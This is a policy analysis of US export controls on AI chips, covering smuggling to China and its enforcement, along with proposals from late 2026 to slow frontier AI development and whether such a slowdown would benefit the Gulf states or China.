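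Ownership and headquarters can also change. The AI company Manus, for example, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. A test based on headquarters and parent companies may not cover a company that really has moved, even if many of its engineers and customers are still Chinese. A stricter test would catch more evasion, but also more companies that have cut their ties with China, which Washington presumably wants them to do.

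The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a broader ownership test, the 50% rule that applied to Nexperia, but suspended it for a year. The suspension is set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extends it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### How much diversion is there?

Diversion is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s there by the end of 2025.

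The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts chips in a single year, while the other adds up several years and converts newer chips into H100 equivalents, so a smuggled GB300 counts as more than one. Both have very wide ranges, and neither shows whether smuggling rose or fell after a particular rule.

Court cases give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, a small fraction of either central estimate. The gap could mean that investigators miss most smuggling or that the estimates are too high. The first explanation is probably closer to the truth, because prosecutors take years to build a case and charge only what they can prove.

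These estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, because those chips never entered China. Some of that rental will now be illegal unless the operator gets a licence. Measured diversion could therefore rise after November 2026 even if nobody's behaviour changes.

If all 879,868 chips that BIS approved reached China, they would add more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled there by the end of 2025. Stopping diversion matters much less to China's total computing power if Washington permits sales on this scale, although licensed sales let officials choose the buyers and the chips.

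### Inspectors and location checks

BIS has few people abroad to check any of this. Grunewald and Fist found that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since increased the bureau's budget by more than a fifth for 2026, but the officers also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and every other controlled product. The November rule will add licence applications from five countries and probably from data centres elsewhere.

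An inspector at a data centre can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the sales records. To find out who uses the chips, the inspector needs customer contracts, payment records and logs showing whose work ran on which machines, and the customer may be a reseller that keeps its own records in another country.

One proposal is to make the chips report where they are. Bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

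maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip can never seem closer than it is. The weak point is that someone who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the messages while the chip worked somewhere else.

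In 2025 Nvidia built software that checks where its chips are, but made it optional. Nobody has yet shown that such checks work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat them. The checks may also put off buyers. In July 2025, while Congress was considering them, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had "backdoors". Buyers in other countries could ask the same question, and a Chinese competitor would have reason to encourage them.

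A location check cannot detect forbidden renting. The chips in Jakarta would pass no matter who rented them, because they are in Jakarta. Enforcing the November rule through hardware would require chips that report something about their users or the work they are doing, and few customers would put confidential data on such chips.

### When the host government has to agree

American officials have no police powers in Malaysia or the UAE. They need the host government's permission to inspect a building, and they rely on its courts to punish anyone the United States cannot arrest. But the United States can penalise a company whose government refuses an inspection. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that if a government blocked an inspection for 60 days, the company would go on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days BIS could move it to the Entity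 List. China, which had been slow to allow inspections, began to cooperate. In December 2022 BIS took 25 Chinese organisations off the unverified list after completing its checks.

In the November rule, BIS threatens governments more directly. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system.

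Southeast Asian governments have cooperated to some extent, on their own terms. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. Its ministers said the country did not have to enforce other states' unilateral controls. In July 2025 Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for re-exporting American AI chips. This helps Washington track the chips, but it does not stop Chinese companies from renting them inside Malaysia. Malaysia earns money from such customers and has no law against serving them.

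The Gulf governments have more reason to help, because they want many more chips. Qatar's agreement with Washington has a heading on remote access, and G42 announced its own monitoring system. The governments' cooperation will be most reliable while they are still waiting for deliveries.

### Blocking laws in Europe and China

A government can also forbid companies to obey foreign rules. The EU's 1996 blocking statute bars European companies from complying with certain American laws and lets them recover damages. It applies only to the laws it lists, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The Export Control Reform Act is not on the list, but the Commission could propose adding it.

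Experience suggests this would not achieve much. In 2018 the EU updated the statute to protect trade with Iran after Trump brought back American sanctions, but Total, Siemens and other large companies left Iran anyway because they had far more business in the United States. ASML would face the same choice, and it also cannot build its machines without American parts. The EU has little reason to defend a Malaysian data centre's right to rent chips to Chinese companies. The MATCH Act is more likely to provoke the EU, because it would apply American rules to a European manufacturer against its own government's wishes.

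China's laws are broader. Since 2021 its commerce ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply. A law against foreign sanctions, passed the same year, lets the government freeze assets and refuse visas. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide about using Huawei's Ascend chips, the ministry said anyone who helped carry out the American measure might be breaking Chinese law.

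The American threat is usually worse than the Chinese one for a data centre in Thailand. BIS can cut off the chips it needs, whereas a Chinese court can do little to a company without assets in China. A company with factories or many customers in China is in a more difficult position. But Beijing has had more success with ordinary trade pressure, as in the Nexperia dispute, than with blocking laws.

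### How much lies outside American control?

Washington can reach a foreign data centre through its operator or through its chips. If an American company runs it, US courts and regulators can give that company orders directly. If a foreign company runs it on American-designed chips, BIS can use the licence for the next shipment as leverage.

Measured by investment, American companies operate about half of a set of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Investment is a more useful measure than the number of projects, because one huge campus can hold more chips than dozens of small sites. But it is only an approximate guide to computing power, since it also covers land and buildings, and some of the projects may never open. The figure also classifies projects by operator, although an American company may rent an entire building that a local company runs.

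The United States has no direct control over the operators of the other half of the projects, measured by investment, but it can still exert control through its rules on chips. A project is outside both kinds of control only if a foreign company runs it without chips subject to those rules. For advanced AI, that usually means using Huawei's chips, which are scarce and mostly stay in China. The share of foreign AI computing power outside both kinds of control must therefore be small for now.

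In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors, but the government withdrew the announcement within a day or so. Even at full size, the project would have been far smaller than the clusters American companies were building.

Chinese cloud companies could eventually make a bigger difference. Alibaba already runs data centres in Dubai and has a cloud joint venture in Riyadh. It needs American permission to fill them with Nvidia's best chips, but if Chinese manufacturers could supply enough good chips, it would no longer need that permission and the November rule would not apply to those data centres.

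## Autumn 2026: would a Western slowdown benefit the Gulf or China?

In the second half of 2026, employees of AI companies, Anthropic's chief executive and members of Congress proposed ways to slow frontier AI. Unlike export controls, which hold back foreign rivals, most of these proposals would hold back the leading American developers, making others more likely to gain.

The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, says that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because of recursive self-improvement, and could outpace people's ability to control the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This suggests how much a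 developer might lose if it could not use its newest model for research, though it does not mean that progress is eight times as fast.

### What the proposals would do

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, and acknowledged that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

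On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The newest element is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

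Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström argues that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate and that developers need to stop, not slow down a little.

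*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which relied on audits and incident reports.
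- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into a model. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

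Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

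| Proposal | Would it bind companies abroad? | Would it limit chip exports? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | No, it binds nobody | No, it does not mention chips |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Only those that American law can reach | Not directly, but Amodei wants tight controls on China alongside it |
| Anthropic's own delays | No, only Anthropic | No |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Perhaps those that release models in the United States | Not among their main provisions |
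| Sanders–Casar ban | Not beyond American jurisdiction, though it would make a worldwide ban US policy | It names export controls as a tool but sets no limit on chips |

None of these would stop a company in Abu Dhabi or Hangzhou from training a model that it never sells to Americans.

### The objection that rivals would gain

The case against slowing down is strongest if AI is about to do most AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, the first company to automate research could keep widening its lead, and a three-month delay at the wrong moment could give a rival a lasting advantage instead of the usual three-month one. The rival could also promise to slow down and carry on in secret.

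Amodei accepts much of this argument. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticises Amodei's talk of a race but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the call.

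Amodei proposes slowing down without giving up the lead, and protecting that lead with export controls. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Amodei and Huang both have money at stake, as their companies did in the dispute over the Diffusion Rule.

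In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the lead at only 6 to 12 months. A delay of that length would use up the lead unless export controls widen it or China slows down too.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, makes this point more strongly in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research first, to gain time and show that it is serious. If China refused a deal and raced ahead, Lifland thinks American developers should resume, but no faster than they had to.

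Bauschard questions whether the lead matters as much as both men suppose. A slightly better model does not bring military domination by itself, because factories, energy and allies matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those, the country that built it might not still control it. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a few benchmark points as a matter of survival, but it is less reassuring if automated research could turn those points into a much larger gap.

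A delay can also protect a lead. Anthropic postponed its next model mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The six-week delay is short compared with the lead of many months that the theft of a model could wipe out overnight.

### What a developer would need in the Gulf

The Gulf has few frontier developers of its own, so it would gain mainly if companies moved there to avoid a slowdown. The UAE is the most likely destination.

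| Need | Position in the UAE in December 2026 | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | G42 and eight American companies can import them without a licence, and others can rent from them | Washington, the chipmakers or the landlord |
| Weights | BIS dropped its general control on weights in November | Washington, by letter, or the developer's home government |
| Staff | The country trains few of its own specialists | The engineers, or Washington if they are American |
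| Power | Two buildings for 200 megawatts are finished, out of a planned 5 gigawatts | The Emirati government |
| Physical security | Iranian attacks damaged data centres in 2026 | The Emirati government, or the American forces that help to defend the country |

Those two buildings could already support a serious developer. At the power use implied by the November 2025 approvals, 200 megawatts would run about 70,000 GB300s, with the processing power of about 266,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days, or ten times that in under four months. A developer would need more chips for experiments and for serving customers, but electricity would not be the first obstacle.

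Staffing might be an obstacle to moving AI work to the Gulf. A company cannot make several hundred researchers move their families to a city near a recent war zone. Their willingness to go would depend on how long they expected the slowdown at home to last, and few people would emigrate to avoid a 90-day wait.

### Four ways to slow down

If the EU acted alone, it would have few frontier developers to slow. France's Mistral could move to Abu Dhabi and rent chips from G42, because the American rule on rented computing power does not cover French customers. Washington could find a way to stop the move but would have little reason to. Mistral would then escape EU rules on how it trains models or uses them internally, but it would still have to follow the rules on what it sells in Europe. American developers would carry on at home and, if the rules were strict enough, keep their best models out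 of Europe. The frontier would hardly slow, and most of the benefit would go to the United States.

If the United States slowed AI development alone and left chip exports open, the result would depend on whether the law covered American companies' work abroad. Congress could write it that way. The October 2022 chip rule already stopped American citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip plants, even with foreign equipment. But if the law covered only work in the United States, OpenAI and xAI could move their training to the UAE, where both can import unlimited chips without a licence. Anthropic is not on the list of approved buyers, so it would have to apply or rent from a company that is.

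Foreign developers would stay outside the law either way, and they might get chips more easily. The United States took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. If American companies bought a tenth less and the chipmakers sold the difference abroad, everyone else could buy about 35% more. A full halt might reduce American purchases that much. A wait on research use probably would not, because companies could keep training and selling models.

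If Washington acted alone and also tightened export controls, a move to the Gulf would become much harder. BIS could immediately take G42 and the American companies off its list. The chips already in the UAE would keep working, so developers there could continue for a while, though their hardware would fall further behind each year. Washington would lose goodwill, and other buyers would notice that it had broken the bargain.

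A joint slowdown by the United States and its allies would leave a developer with almost nowhere to buy new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) point out that so few companies make the chips, memory and chipmaking machines that the allies could track every advanced chip from the factory, or stop production altogether. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025) propose production quotas, a worldwide chip register and limits built into the hardware, but admit that many of the hardware controls are not ready. The allies also lack political agreement, as the Dutch government is still fighting American rules on which machines ASML can sell to China.

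Existing chips are the weak point of a joint slowdown. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it traced to the companies that own them. It located the data centres for just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

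A hidden site just under that size would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 36 days two years later. Allies could therefore enforce a slowdown of a year or two much more easily than one of ten years.

### Would anyone supply a compute haven?

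A "compute haven", like a tax haven, would be a country where developers could do what other governments forbid. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives the main reason to think one could not last. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only one to three companies can do the work at many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods under international nuclear export controls. The states that control the chip supply could therefore agree to sell only to countries with certified safety rules for frontier AI. A country that offered to host unregulated developers would then be unable to get the chips they need.

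This is a sound account of what the chip-producing states could do, but the UAE's case is evidence that they may not want to do it. The UAE has no law comparable to the AI Act, yet in July 2026 Washington let the country's leading AI company import advanced chips without a licence or a limit. BIS did not ask for rules on frontier AI in return.

The UAE is not a compute haven today, because the United States has no slowdown to escape. If Congress imposed one, Washington would have a new reason to withdraw the exemption, and Belfield's argument might then hold. But officials would have to act quickly, because every month of licence-free imports adds chips that nobody can take back. The Gulf governments, Nvidia and the American companies with data centres there would all lobby against a change.

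Belfield also assumes that more compute will remain the main route to better AI, and concedes that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough or developers could spread training over many small sites. In 2024 Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. A country with that much power and enough chips could host any work the frontier developers wanted to do.

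### China would not need anyone to move

China has its own developers, engineers and power stations, so an American slowdown would risk letting it catch up even if it attracted no foreign companies.

China's main constraint is its access to chips, which Washington has been loosening. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers would add more than 40% to that. If American developers slowed down while Washington allowed those shipments, both decisions would narrow the American lead. If Washington blocked the shipments during a slowdown, China might be no better off than under the present policy.

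Tighter controls would not stop China from using what it already has. Its developers have produced strong models with a fraction of the compute American developers use, partly by finding more efficient methods. If Anthropic is right that some of them also copy American models through distillation, slower American progress would slow those developers too.

It is unknown whether Beijing would agree to slow down, and it did not respond to Amodei's September call. Amodei also welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline would be useful in an emergency, but it would not let either side check what the other is training.

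### What a 90-day delay would cost

Epoch AI's data show the best score on its Capabilities Index rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If American developers stopped all progress for 90 days, they would lose:

14 × (90 ÷ 365) ≈ 3.5 points

Amodei estimates the lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which is 7 to 14 points at that rate. Mozilla's comparison of closed models with the best open-weight ones, which are mostly Chinese, gives a smaller lead.

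| Estimate of the American lead | Points | Share that a 90-day halt would use up |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, upper end | 14 | 25% |
| Average gap, Mozilla | 8 | 43% |
| Amodei, lower end | 7 | 49% |
| Gap on 1 September 2026, Mozilla | 5 | 69% |

On these figures, the Americans would keep their lead after one halt but might lose it after two. The gaps reported by the index and Mozilla are measured from test scores, but they cover only published models and provide little information about specific abilities such as hacking. Amodei's range is one competitor's estimate. The conclusion also depends on a guess that Chinese developers would keep improving at their old rate while the Americans stood still.

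No comparable figure seems to exist for the Gulf. The UAE's best-known reasoning model was built on a Chinese model that was already about a year old, so its developers are presumably further behind than Chinese developers. A 90-day halt would narrow their gap with the frontier but still leave them far behind.

The rate of 14 points a year may be out of date. Mozilla treats eight points as about four months of progress, which implies 24 points a year. At that rate, a 90-day halt would mean losing about six points of progress, enough to eliminate the September gap. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, though development speed and index points are different measures.

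Amodei's waiting period is also much milder than a halt. During the wait a developer could sell its new model, train the next one and keep using older models for research. Parekh notes that Anthropic's 14-day version also leaves the new model available for safety and security work. The developer would lose the research that the new model could have done beyond what the old one can do, which may be small if the two are similar.

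The cost grows if AI does more of the research and new models arrive faster. A developer that finishes a model every six months would lose its help for half of its time as the newest model. If models came every three months, each would be obsolete by the time the developer could use it. Lifland's forecasting model suggests how this might add up:

| Delay | Until AI can fully automate AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
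|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days after every improvement | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |
| 14 days after every improvement | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These are median forecasts with very wide ranges. They also assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay has an effect of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. This is probably a slight underestimate.

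A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of a 6-to-12-month lead unless China's progress also slowed. The wait could also help Chinese developers directly. If an American company sold its new model during the 90 days, a Chinese developer with an account in another country could use it for AI research before the American company could.
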